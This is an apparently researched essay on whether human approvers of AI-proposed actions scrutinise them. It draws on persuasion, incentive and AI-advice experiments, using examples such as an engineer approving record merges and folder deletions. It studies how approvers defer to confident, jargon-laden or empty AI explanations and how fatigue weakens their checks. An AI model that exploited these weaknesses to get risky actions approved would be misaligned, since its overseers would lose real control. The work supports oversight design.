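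On this view, experiments had made arguments and cues look different by accident. Simply Psychology summarises two of Kruglanski and Thompson's criticisms:

- **Length and difficulty.** The arguments were usually long and complex, and the cues were short and simple, so only motivated people bothered with the arguments. When information about an expert took the form of a résumé several pages long, it persuaded only people who were thinking hard, much as arguments do.
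- **Relevance.** The arguments often had more bearing on the question than the cues did. When researchers make the two equally relevant, the difference between them tends to disappear.

Supporters of the elaboration likelihood model reply that the same information can persuade in different ways. In Simply Psychology's example, a tired patient may accept advice because it comes from a doctor, while a patient facing major surgery examines the doctor's credentials carefully. By this reasoning, the result with the long résumé fits the model, because facts about a source can serve as arguments when they bear on the merits. Simply Psychology says that this result contradicts the model's claim that source cues are always peripheral, but Petty and Cacioppo's model makes no such claim.

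The reply has a weakness, because a theory that lets any feature play any role can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers also usually infer how hard people were thinking from the same pattern of agreement they want to explain, which again makes the explanation look circular. The unimodel avoids some of this by relying only on how difficult and how relevant each piece of evidence is, both of which researchers can measure in advance.

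The razor experiment poses a problem for the unimodel. Most people in the pretest thought fame was irrelevant to a razor's quality, yet endorsements by famous athletes raised the uninvolved students' ratings by more than a point. If those students were reasoning from evidence, they were using evidence that people like them had considered irrelevant. Kruglanski and Thompson could answer that the students applied a rule they would have rejected if they had thought about it, such as that people they like use good products. But the theory becomes hard to refute once it allows rules that people don't know they hold.

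For an approver, the unimodel shifts attention from the subject of the evidence to its form. The AI system could support its request to merge 412 pairs of records in any of these ways:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **About the system** | "Rated 'trusted' by your company" | The results of its last 300 merges, with each error explained |
| **About the change** | "The tax numbers match in all 412 pairs" | A comparison of the two records in every pair |

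The unimodel predicts that high stakes will make the engineer more willing to use the long evidence in both rows, provided she has the time and capacity. She might study the 300 earlier merges carefully and then approve the change largely because of the system's record, which would still be careful reasoning. With little at stake, she would use whatever was short, including a short fact about the change. A company could therefore help tired or indifferent approvers notice a problem by putting the decisive fact in a few plain words at the top, such as "3 of the 412 pairs have different tax numbers". The elaboration likelihood model supports much the same advice, because a clear, brief fact also takes less ability to understand. But someone has to know which fact is decisive, and a system that has misread the tax-number column would put the wrong one at the top.

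## Whether higher stakes make people check more carefully

The optimist's argument about AI approvals has five premises:

1. The approver perceives the stakes.
2. Perceived stakes raise her motivation to think.
3. She can judge the reasons she gets.
4. Her effort lasts over many requests.
5. Judging the reasons well catches the harmful action.

Together, the five premises imply that high-stakes approvals get real scrutiny, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them fails, so modest doubts about each add up. If, for illustration, each step works for 80% of the requests that get past the steps before it, the whole chain works for about a third of all requests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

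Premises 1 and 2 concern the stakes. Premise 3 depends on whether she can test what an expert system tells her, and premise 4 depends on how repetition affects her attention. Premise 5 fails when a harmful request comes with a good argument.

### A danger the approver can't see yet

Only the stakes an approver perceives can motivate her, and these may differ from the actual stakes. A red warning box can make a trivial change look alarming, and an approver may not notice that a change is irreversible if a dull sentence describes it.

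Suppose the AI system asks the engineer to approve "Remove old temporary files (3 folders)". Two of the folders hold temporary files. The third has a similar name but holds the only backup of the customer database, which a colleague put there during a rushed repair. To discover this, the engineer would have to open the list of folders and think about the third name. The request gives her no reason to do so, because deleting temporary files is one of the safest things a system can ask to do. Unless she already knows what is in the third folder, the high stakes can't motivate her to check, because she isn't aware of them.

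In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 20 are harmful. Eight of the 20 look dangerous from the first line and 12 look routine. An engineer who examines every dangerous-looking request perfectly and skims the rest will catch eight. A bigger bonus for accuracy would not raise that number as long as she uses the first line to decide what to read closely. She could read every request as though it might be dangerous, but she would then be relying on a habit that she had to keep up through 980 harmless requests. Software could also alert her before she reads, for example by flagging the deletion of any folder that has no copy elsewhere.

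Delay can hide stakes too. If an engineer approves a system's request to keep payment logs for one year instead of seven, nothing goes wrong until a tax inspection, by which time the engineer may have another job. The exam experiment can't show whether delay alone reduces scrutiny, because Petty and colleagues changed both the exam's date and who would sit it. A proper test would vary only when the same people face the same consequence.

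### Believing that someone else will check

An approver may know how much damage an action could do and still feel that little depends on her review. In a 1980 study by Petty, Stephen Harkins and Kipling Williams, people who believed they shared the job of evaluating a message with a group thought about it less than people who believed they were evaluating it alone, and the quality of the arguments affected their opinions less.

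A 1985 article, *Cognitive effort in additive task groups*, reports a similar result for judgments that combine several pieces of information. In an experiment with 41 people, individual judges used more of the available information, and weighted it more consistently, than people who were among several evaluators. The sample was small, and the experiment did not involve a consequential action.

The engineer has many reasons to think she isn't the only check. Automated tests may run after she approves, a colleague may review the release, and the AI system may have its own safety filter. Relying on these is sensible if they work and if the people behind them aren't relying on her. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 90% of bad changes working alone, and they make their mistakes independently. Together they would miss 1%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 60%, together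 they miss 16%, while one diligent reviewer would miss 10%.

The stakes of an action can differ from the stakes of one person's decision about it. An action might destroy every customer's account history, but an engineer deciding on it sees the stakes of that decision as the loss multiplied by the chance that nobody else would stop it.

### More time, same mistakes

Premise 2 is only that perceived stakes make people think harder, but the optimist also needs the extra thinking to improve their judgment. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Cognitive Biases*, using unusually large sums. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems on which people reliably make mistakes. Some students could win 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others 13,000 (about $130), which was more than the median student's monthly income. The bonus appeared in red on the screen,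 and two-thirds of the answers to a later question about its size were exactly right.

In one problem, people work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people think of 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. The right answer is 5. In another problem, people estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for cancer has the disease. One woman in a hundred has it, and the test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance is only about 7.8%, and most people guess far higher. In a third problem, people choose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true.

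| Problem | Time, small bonus | Time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball type | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Probability, in percentages | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| Probability, in counts with a diagram | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract rule | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
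| Cards, rule about underage drinking | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

With the large bonus, students spent 39% longer on average across all the tasks, so the money made them try harder. But accuracy improved by a statistically reliable amount only on the bat-and-ball problems. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and the number shifted their estimates just as much when $130 was at stake. Researchers who forecast the results had expected performance to be about 25% better with the large bonus than with the small one.

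Enke and colleagues suggest that the difficulty often lies in finding the right way to approach a problem. Anyone who suspects that the ball doesn't cost 10 shillings can check by adding up the prices, but someone who doesn't know how to combine the three numbers in the cancer problem may make no progress even with another two minutes. An extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of answering it correctly, though slower students may have differed in other ways.

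*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, a preregistered study of 1,706 people, found similar results. Paying people for accuracy improved their performance a little, and making them think fast clearly worsened it, but the evidence that slower thinking helped was equivocal. An engineer who rushes an approval is therefore likely to do worse, though taking extra time may barely help.

Both kinds of problem turn up in requests. If the system says it will merge 412 pairs of records and the attached list has 500, a motivated engineer will probably notice. But extra reading won't reveal the placeholder tax numbers if she doesn't know about them. Unlike the Nairobi students, who had only the question in front of them, she could put her extra effort into querying the database or asking a colleague.

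### Wrong advice with money at stake

In three experiments with 2,508 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied whether AI advice was available and whether money was at stake. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that their language model almost always got wrong. Half the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for "I don't know". The other half had no money at stake.

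| Experiment | Outcome | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment rule explained once | "I don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| | Correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Advice on request, reminder at every question | "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| | Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, reminder at every question | "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
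| | Correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

The experiments give some support to Premise 2. In all three, people with access to the AI answered more questions correctly when money was at stake. When the advice was optional, they also asked for it less often. On average, they requested it on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in the first experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the second. The advice was the same with or without money at stake, so participants must have treated it differently.

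Having money at stake improved accuracy much less than the AI's advice reduced it. Even with money at stake, people with access to the AI got roughly eight questions in ten wrong. In the first experiment, the payment rule would have cost them about 38 cents each on average, while answering "I don't know" six times would have cost nothing. They don't seem to have realised this. They rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for people who had money at stake but no AI. The heuristic-systematic model can readily explain this if money raised the confidence people wanted, but the advice raised their actual confidence by more.

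The reminders are relevant to premise 1. In the first experiment, participants read the payment rule only once, and money barely changed how often those with AI access said "I don't know". When a reminder appeared with every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose by about six points. Marcoccia and colleagues also dropped the questions about confidence from the later experiments, so the reminders may not explain the whole increase. Still, a company that explains the dangers of database changes in a training course but shows no warning at the moment of approval is closer to the first experiment.

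Ten cents is a small incentive, and participants could do little to test the advice except search their memories or the web. People did better with puzzles they could work out. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used problems of the bat-and-ball type, the only kind on which the large bonus reliably helped in Nairobi. An AI assistant gave the right answer to some problems and a confident wrong answer to others. In an experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant and its answer was wrong, they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier.

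Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this to organisations as the more optimistic finding in the data. It is less encouraging for approvals, because the experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which one worked. Feedback alone may explain much of the effect, since it made a large difference in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, and the engineer would rarely get feedback in time. Even with both payment and feedback, people accepted wrong advice more than half the time.

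A smaller experiment found the opposite effect. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up bone disease from X-rays of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI system that was wrong about 12 of the 40 X-rays. Both groups could keep a bonus if they were accurate enough:

- **Low stakes.** The bonus was £1.50, with reductions below 75% accuracy. Johnson described the disease as mild and the treatment as low-risk.
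- **Raised stakes.** The bonus was £4.50, with reductions below 90% accuracy. Johnson described the disease as life-threatening and the treatment as invasive, and the screen carried a warning.

Johnson predicted that higher stakes would make people more accurate and less likely to accept wrong advice. Participants with higher stakes took longer over each diagnosis, but they were no more accurate and accepted wrong advice more often, a small to medium effect. When participants had first made the right diagnosis alone and then saw the AI contradict it, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with raised stakes. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .054).

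With low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis that the AI contradicted, and one standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds. With raised stakes, the odds hardly changed with time (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Johnson describes the raised-stakes group as deferring more the longer they deliberated, but these estimates suggest only that the extra time didn't help. He suggests that people who couldn't confirm their own judgment may have turned to the AI under pressure, perhaps partly to share the responsibility.

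The study had only 52 participants, so its result could easily fail to replicate. The raised-stakes condition also combined a larger bonus, a stricter target and a frightening description, any of which could have caused the difference. When Johnson asked how important the task was, the median answer in both groups was 5 out of 5. Either the warning did little to change how serious the task seemed, or the low-stakes group was already at the top of the scale.

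Despite its weaknesses, this experiment is the only one that resembles the engineer's position in describing harm to someone else, though the patient was imaginary. Marcoccia and colleagues, like Shaw and Nave, varied how much participants themselves could earn, which is closer to outcome-relevant involvement than to stakes. Their results show that people reject somewhat more wrong advice when their own money depends on it, but not that they would do so to protect strangers.

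### What checking costs

These results conflict less if people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, applied this idea from behavioural economics to AI advice. They thought people accepted wrong advice partly as a strategic choice, whereas earlier researchers had blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. They tested this with 731 people who looked for the exits of mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze and was sometimes wrong.

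Three of the experiments varied how hard it was to check the suggestion. People accepted more wrong exits as the mazes got harder. Highlighting the AI's proposed route on the maze reduced these errors in the hard mazes, but not detectably in the easier ones. Writing the same route out in words ("left, left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, presumably because following the words was nearly as much work as solving the maze. In one version the route turned blue where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it.

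In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for 1 cent per maze in one half of the session and 50 cents per maze in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits for 50 cents, as the theory predicts. But highlighting the route had more than twice the effect of the higher reward (2.47 against 0.93 in the statistical analysis).

For the engineer, the closest equivalent to the highlighted route would be to show the two customer records side by side with any differences marked. This wouldn't work as well as the highlighted route did in the maze, because a route through a wall is plainly wrong, while a placeholder tax number looks like any other.

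Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the weighing as a formula. Let *a* be the chance of a right decision if the person accepts the AI's advice, and *h* the chance if she works the matter out herself. Let *S* be how much better a right decision is for her than a wrong one, and *k* the cost of her effort. Accepting the advice is worth *a* × *S* to her, counting from the wrong outcome, and working it out is worth *h* × *S* − *k*. She therefore makes the effort only if

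(*h* − *a*) × *S* > *k*

The benefit of checking is the stakes multiplied by the improvement a person expects from her effort. In the invented example below, an engineer needs 10 minutes to check a merge, and she measures every loss in minutes of work.

| What she believes | Loss if the merge is wrong, *S* | Expected improvement, *h* − *a* | Value of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
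| She counts only her own repair work | 300 minutes | 1 percentage point | 3 minutes | No |
| She counts the customers' losses too | 3,000 minutes | 1 percentage point | 30 minutes | Yes |
| She counts the customers' losses but thinks the system almost never errs | 3,000 minutes | 0.1 percentage points | 3 minutes | No |

In the second row, counting the customers' losses raises the stakes tenfold and makes the check worthwhile. In the third, a tenfold drop in what she expects to find cancels that increase. If she thinks she would never catch an error that the system had missed, then *h* − *a* is zero and checking isn't worthwhile, however high the stakes. The formula leaves out other reasons to check, such as wanting to be able to tell customers that she did. It also assumes that she knows how reliable she and the system are, and people in the film experiments were badly wrong about that.

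One of Shaw and Nave's experiments fits this account poorly. They gave some of 485 people only 30 seconds for each puzzle, which makes thinking for oneself harder. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without, whereas the formula predicts that the limit would increase this rate. However, consulting the assistant also takes time, and acceptance may already have been too high to rise much.

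Holstein and colleagues used the formula to design a bonus for independent work. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI system's suggestion beside each one. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups, so the experiment changed what the money rewarded and left its total alone:

- **Standard pay.** People earned 6 pence for every correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's.
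- **Flat bonus.** They earned 3 pence for a correct answer and 3 pence more if they had chosen to work it out themselves.
- **Targeted bonus.** They earned 3 pence for a correct answer and 6 pence more for working it out, but only on photographs where the AI was unsure.

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the task | 51% | 13% | 20% |
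| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to work it out, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

Both bonuses greatly changed how often people accepted the AI's suggestion outright but had almost no effect on their accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as highly significant, but with 60 people in each group, differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation would normally be well within chance. Their weighting of the data probably overstates the certainty. The clearest gain was under the targeted bonus, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57% on photographs that people typically classified better than the AI did.

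Some of the people who chose to work out the answer themselves and then gave the AI's answer had surely looked at the photograph and agreed with the AI. Others told the researchers they had claimed the task as their own because that paid more. A company that rewarded engineers for opening the full details of each request would probably see a similar jump in the number opened but learn very little about how many the engineers had read.

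## Deference to experts and AI systems when the stakes are high

Premise 3 of the optimist's argument is that the approver can judge the reasons she gets. Suppose the AI system explains a merge of customer records as an "exact match on tax identifier, null-safe comparison". The engineer can ask whether the comparison treats placeholder numbers as missing. A finance manager who handles approvals while she is on holiday may worry more about the customers than she does, but he can't ask that question because he doesn't understand the explanation.

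Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, divide ability into *capability*, which is having the relevant knowledge and being able to bring it to mind, and *capacity*, which is having enough free attention to use it. A doctor who diagnoses a slipped disc from a scan needs a rule (this pattern means a slipped disc) and an observation (this scan shows the pattern). An approver likewise needs to know that a placeholder tax number doesn't identify anyone and to notice that these records contain placeholders. The finance manager lacks capability, so more free attention wouldn't help. The engineer has capability but may lack capacity if she reads the request during a video call.

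Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock on people's capacity to evaluate arguments, in which distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less persuasive. An engineer distracted by a video call could therefore be easier to convince of a bad merge and harder to convince of a good one.

### Knowing enough to judge

Wood and colleagues studied capability with 120 students, most of whom supported protecting the environment. The students had two minutes to list what they knew about the subject and two more to list what they had done about it. The researchers divided them into three groups by the number of entries. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. He gave either three strong arguments, backed by sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or three weak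 ones, backed by sources such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. Each argument came in a short version or in one about twice as long with essentially the same information.

The table shows how much each feature increased agreement with the interview, on a 15-point scale and after adjusting for the students' earlier opinions.

| Knowledge of the subject | Strong minus weak arguments | Long minus short arguments |
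|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| High | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The well-informed students responded to the quality of the arguments, while the ill-informed students responded to their length. The −0.8 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that knowledge changed the effects of quality and length is also fairly weak, with overall p values of about .07 and .17.

The ill-informed students noticed which arguments were better. They rated the validity of the strong messages at about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones at 6.4, similar to the well-informed students' ratings (10.3 and 5.8). Yet the strong messages didn't change their opinions more than the weak ones did. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students judged quality from surface features, such as statistics and reputable sources, and didn't trust that judgment enough to rely on it. The finance manager might similarly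 sense that a reason is weak and allow the change anyway, so a company that asked him to rate the system's reasons could overestimate how well he uses them.

Knowledge and interest are hard to separate here. In a pretest, students who could list more about the environment also cared more about it (a correlation of .51), so interest might account for some of the result. General diligence is an unlikely explanation, because knowledge of a different topic didn't predict how students responded to the interview.

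The dissertation that Eagly supervised seems to conflict with this experiment, because it found that involvement increased sensitivity to argument quality only among people who knew little. Both results could be right if knowledgeable people judge the arguments whether or not they are involved, while others do so only when they are. In that case, motivation can make up for some lack of knowledge if the arguments are simple enough for a newcomer to judge.

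### How worry can strengthen a cue

In the exam experiment, students who might have to sit the exam paid little attention to the source. But the heuristic-systematic model allows that high stakes could make people rely more on the source if they can't judge the arguments. Worry makes them want to be more confident in their conclusion, and if they can't get that confidence from the arguments, they have to look elsewhere.

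Suppose, using invented numbers, that the finance manager wants to be 90% sure before he allows the merge. The system's reputation makes him 40% sure. Understanding the reason would make him sure enough, but he can't understand it, so he looks for more cues. A "trusted" badge raises his confidence to 60%, and seeing that the engineer allowed a similar request last week raises it to 85%. He has thought more than an indifferent manager would have, but only about cues. He is still five points short, so he might refuse, ask someone or allow the change uneasily.

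Kruglanski and Thompson cite some evidence for this process. Chaiken and two colleagues argued in 1989 that personal relevance makes people search harder for cues and brings rules of thumb to mind more easily. In a 1988 experiment, Sorrentino and others reported that an expert source had more influence when the issue was personally relevant, but only for people high in "certainty orientation", roughly a preference for what is already clear.

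Petty has suggested several reasons why cues usually lose influence when people think hard. The arguments may outweigh the cue or make the person forget it before deciding. She may give the cue so little thought that it no longer seems impressive, or she may remember it and decide that it is irrelevant. Most of these explanations depend on her having arguments to think about. The finance manager has only one sentence to go on, and he can't understand it. The system's name is still on the screen when he clicks. He also has no reason to call the system's reputation irrelevant, which is what most people called an athlete's endorsement of a razor.

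### An expert source and a vague message

People who can follow an argument may still interpret it differently depending on who makes it. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), Chaiken and Maheswaran described a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100, to two groups. They told one group that only a few people were taking part, that their opinions would count heavily and that shops in their area would sell the machine. They told the other that many people were taking part, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or a leaflet by Kmart, a discount chain. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

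Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that people in the low-importance group followed the source, whatever the arguments. In the high-importance group the result depended on the arguments:

- **Clear arguments that contradicted the source.** People followed the arguments, so *Consumer Reports* couldn't rescue a weak case.
- **Clear arguments that agreed with the source.** Both the arguments and the source affected opinions.
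- **Ambiguous arguments.** People thought about the description, but they had more favourable thoughts about it when they believed it came from *Consumer Reports*. The source also affected their opinions directly.

The high-importance group resembles approvers more closely than the students in the exam experiment do, because its members believed their answers would influence the outcome. Their response to clearly weak arguments supports the optimist. But two engineers can both think about a system's statement that two sets of records "match on most fields" and still respond differently. One who trusts the system may assume that the tax number is among those fields, while one who doesn't may ask which fields differ.

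A second experiment, *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), found something similar when it compared happy and sad students, who all read a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students more and biased their thoughts about the message. The test was preliminary, and because sadness differs from worry, the result may not apply to someone worried about a database.

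People can also supply the missing arguments themselves. In the poll experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students learned only what share of their fellow students supported or opposed a compulsory exam. Students who would have to take the exam thought of reasons that fitted the majority's view, and these reasons shaped their opinions. The other students simply followed the poll. A worried approver who gets a recommendation without reasons from a trusted system might think of a reason for it herself, and then feel that she had examined the case.

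### Jurors and scientific witnesses

Jurors have to make yes-or-no decisions that affect other people's lives, often relying on experts whose work they can't check. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, paid 54 adults from the Princeton area to act as jurors and watch a one-hour video of a trial. In the trial, a worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The company admitted the exposure, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the illness. One scientist testified for each side.

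The worker's scientist had either degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles. He also used either plain words, such as "liver disease", or jargon, such as "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions gave equivalent information. The company's scientist always had impressive credentials and always used jargon.

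| Worker's scientist | Voted for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain words, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain words, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

When the scientist used jargon, impressive credentials almost doubled the jurors' estimate that PCBs were to blame. When he spoke plainly, the jurors found him somewhat more convincing with modest credentials, but the difference wasn't reliable.

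The verdicts are weaker evidence than the article suggests. It reports p = .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but those groups had only 12 and 16 jurors, and at that size the same test gives about p = .18. The difference between the estimates of 96% and 49% was reliable, as was the overall pattern, in which credentials mattered more with jargon.

The jurors understood the facts, answering 7.3 of ten questions about the trial correctly on average, with no reliable difference between the groups. The jargon seems to have made the facts harder to weigh. Cooper and colleagues assumed that jurors were motivated to be fair and did not vary motivation, and no real verdict depended on the answers. The experiment shows that people rely more on credentials when testimony is hard to follow, but it did not test whether higher stakes increase that reliance.

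The scientist with impressive credentials was also more convincing when using jargon than when using plain words. Cooper and colleagues can't fully explain this, but they suggest that the credentials and the jargon may have reinforced each other as cues. An AI system with a good reputation can produce technical language on any subject, so the people who approve its work will often face the same combination. A company that required plain words would give the finance manager something he could judge and also remove one cue.

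Professional responsibility for evaluating evidence doesn't ensure that people do it well. Judges in US federal courts are like approvers in that they decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that judges and attorneys, like juries, are poor at evaluating expert evidence. Cross-examination and an opposing expert help jurors see flaws only some of the time. A company that used a second AI system to argue against the first might get similarly mixed results, especially if the approver couldn't follow either system's argument.

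### When deferring is the better policy

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. In the unimodel, deference is an inference from the rule that experts are usually right, so it is only as good as that rule. A company can test the equivalent rule for an AI system by checking how often the system's past proposals were sound.

Three approvers might have identical approval logs for different reasons, and each would reveal herself in a different test:

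- **Deference without reading.** She allows the change because the system proposed it. If the company replaces the reason with an absurd one, she still allows the change, and afterwards she can't say what the reason was.
- **Reading biased by trust.** She reads the reason charitably. She would probably catch an absurd one, as the answering-machine experiment suggests. To find the bias, the company could show the same vague reason to similar approvers, naming a trusted system to some and an unfamiliar one to others, and ask how good the reason is. Biased readers will rate it higher under the trusted name.
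- **Justified reliance.** She knows the system's record on this kind of change and allows it on that basis. She might miss the absurd reason too, since she may not read it. But if the company tells her that the system has started to make mistakes on merges, she begins to check, whereas an approver who defers out of habit carries on as before.

Her reliance is justified only if the record is good, which the company can check by auditing a random sample of the changes she allowed. Whether it is justified also depends on how well she would do without the system. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The rates below are invented.

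| Policy | Harmful requests caught | Safe requests refused by mistake | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% |
| Finance manager reviews | 10 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 89.2% |
| Engineer reviews | 16 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98.6% |

The finance manager makes more right decisions if he defers, because his review catches ten harmful requests but blocks 98 useful ones. His review is worth having, though, if one harmful change does more damage than about ten mistaken refusals (98 ÷ 10 = 9.8). Deferring is therefore better for rewording help pages, where a mistake causes little more than a delay. For merges that can destroy account histories, even his clumsy review may be better than none, and the engineer's is better still. The company will miss this difference if it looks only at the share of right decisions.

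The system's average record is also weak evidence of how it will handle an unusual case. Three hundred correct merges in databases without placeholder numbers give the engineer little reason to rely on the system in a database that has them.

### Explanations that are empty or belong to another case

An AI system's explanation might help an approver judge a change, or it might only reassure her that a reason exists. Research on empty explanations draws on Langer's copying-machine experiment. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which compares empty AI explanations with ones people can act on, interprets the experiment as showing that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied by one with no content.

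In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants classified how large a prediction model's error was. Everyone saw the data behind the prediction, figures on the model's performance and a breakdown of how much each piece of data had contributed. Some also saw a language model's explanation of the prediction in ordinary language, while others saw its explanation of a different prediction.

| Explanation in words | Answers | Correct | Average confidence |
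|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this case | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another case | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could have arisen by chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a small or even moderate benefit from the right explanation. Confidence rose with the right explanation (p = .002) and with the wrong one, although the second increase just missed statistical significance (p = .051). The two explanations didn't differ reliably in their effect on confidence. In the heuristic-systematic model, people stop thinking once they are confident enough, so an explanation that raises confidence without improving accuracy may lead them to stop sooner.

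Familiar wording may add to the effect. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1997 study by Howard in which "don't put all your eggs in one basket" persuaded distracted or uninvolved people more than the literal equivalent, "don't risk everything on a single venture". A system that describes its merge as "following best practice" might get a similar advantage.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which explanations from AI systems made people rely on the systems too much. People tended to believe long, plausible explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

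*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a more favourable result for explanations in tasks where an AI system drew on more than one kind of data, such as text and images. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them, and explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. The researchers nevertheless warn against concluding that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. When the system gave a separate suggestion for each kind of data, people overrode its wrong advice less often, perhaps because the extra detail looked like extra checking.

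A system could instead report how uncertain it is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises research in which explanations and information about a system's accuracy could increase reliance on it, while stated uncertainty could reduce reliance. That reduction helps only if the system reports uncertainty in the cases it gets wrong, and a system that has misread the tax-number column may report that it is certain.

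### Rejecting good advice

People also rely on AI systems too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw no explanation failed to follow correct advice about 30% of the time. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, even a model that was always right usually failed to persuade people who got no feedback. If approvers behaved like this, they would delay many useful changes.

Higher stakes made people slightly warier of the AI's advice in the film-question experiments but less wary in Johnson's X-ray experiment. People may find it easier to be wary when they can safely decline to answer, and only the film questions had an "I don't know" option.

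Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest why people might defer to experts and AI systems too much or too little. People who want to defend a position choose the rule of thumb that supports it. When an expert agrees with them, they may recall that experts know best, but when the expert's view threatens who they are, they may recall that outsiders can't be trusted. An engineer who built the customer database by hand might decide that no AI system could understand it, while a colleague who campaigned to buy one might decide that it knows best. Kruglanski and Thompson add that someone who distrusts authority may find even a flawed argument more relevant than an expert's reputation.

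*Adjust for Trust* proposes to reduce under-reliance by showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust in the system is low. The researchers expected this to lead people to accept more good advice without an equal increase in the bad advice they accept, and to work better than explaining everything. It avoids further reassuring people who already trust the system too much. But a person's trust may be low because she has noticed something wrong. If the engineer hesitates over a merge because she half remembers the placeholder numbers, a fluent explanation could lead her to dismiss a sound doubt.

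## Fatigue and habit when approvals are repeated

Premise 4 of the optimist's argument is that the approver keeps up her effort over many requests. Most persuasion experiments gave each person a single message, so they can't test this. An engineer who works with an AI system all day may receive dozens or hundreds of requests, and how carefully she reviews the first is weak evidence of how carefully she will review the thirtieth.

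Her attention could decline for at least four reasons:

- **Tiredness.** Hours of demanding decisions leave her less willing to think hard about the next one, whatever it concerns. A rest should help.
- **Habituation.** People stop responding to something that keeps recurring, as they stop hearing a fan. The engineer has seen the same box with the same two buttons so often that she clicks "allow" before she has read the text. A request that looks different should help, and a rest may not.
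- **Distraction.** The request interrupts other work, and she keeps thinking about that work while she answers. This depends on what she is doing, though frequent requests will catch her in the middle of something more often.
- **Expectation.** Nearly every request so far has been harmless, so she reasonably predicts that the next one will be too. News that the system has started to make mistakes should help.

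All four appear in a company's log as a long run of quick approvals. But longer lunch breaks won't help much if the engineers are skimming because the last 400 requests were harmless.

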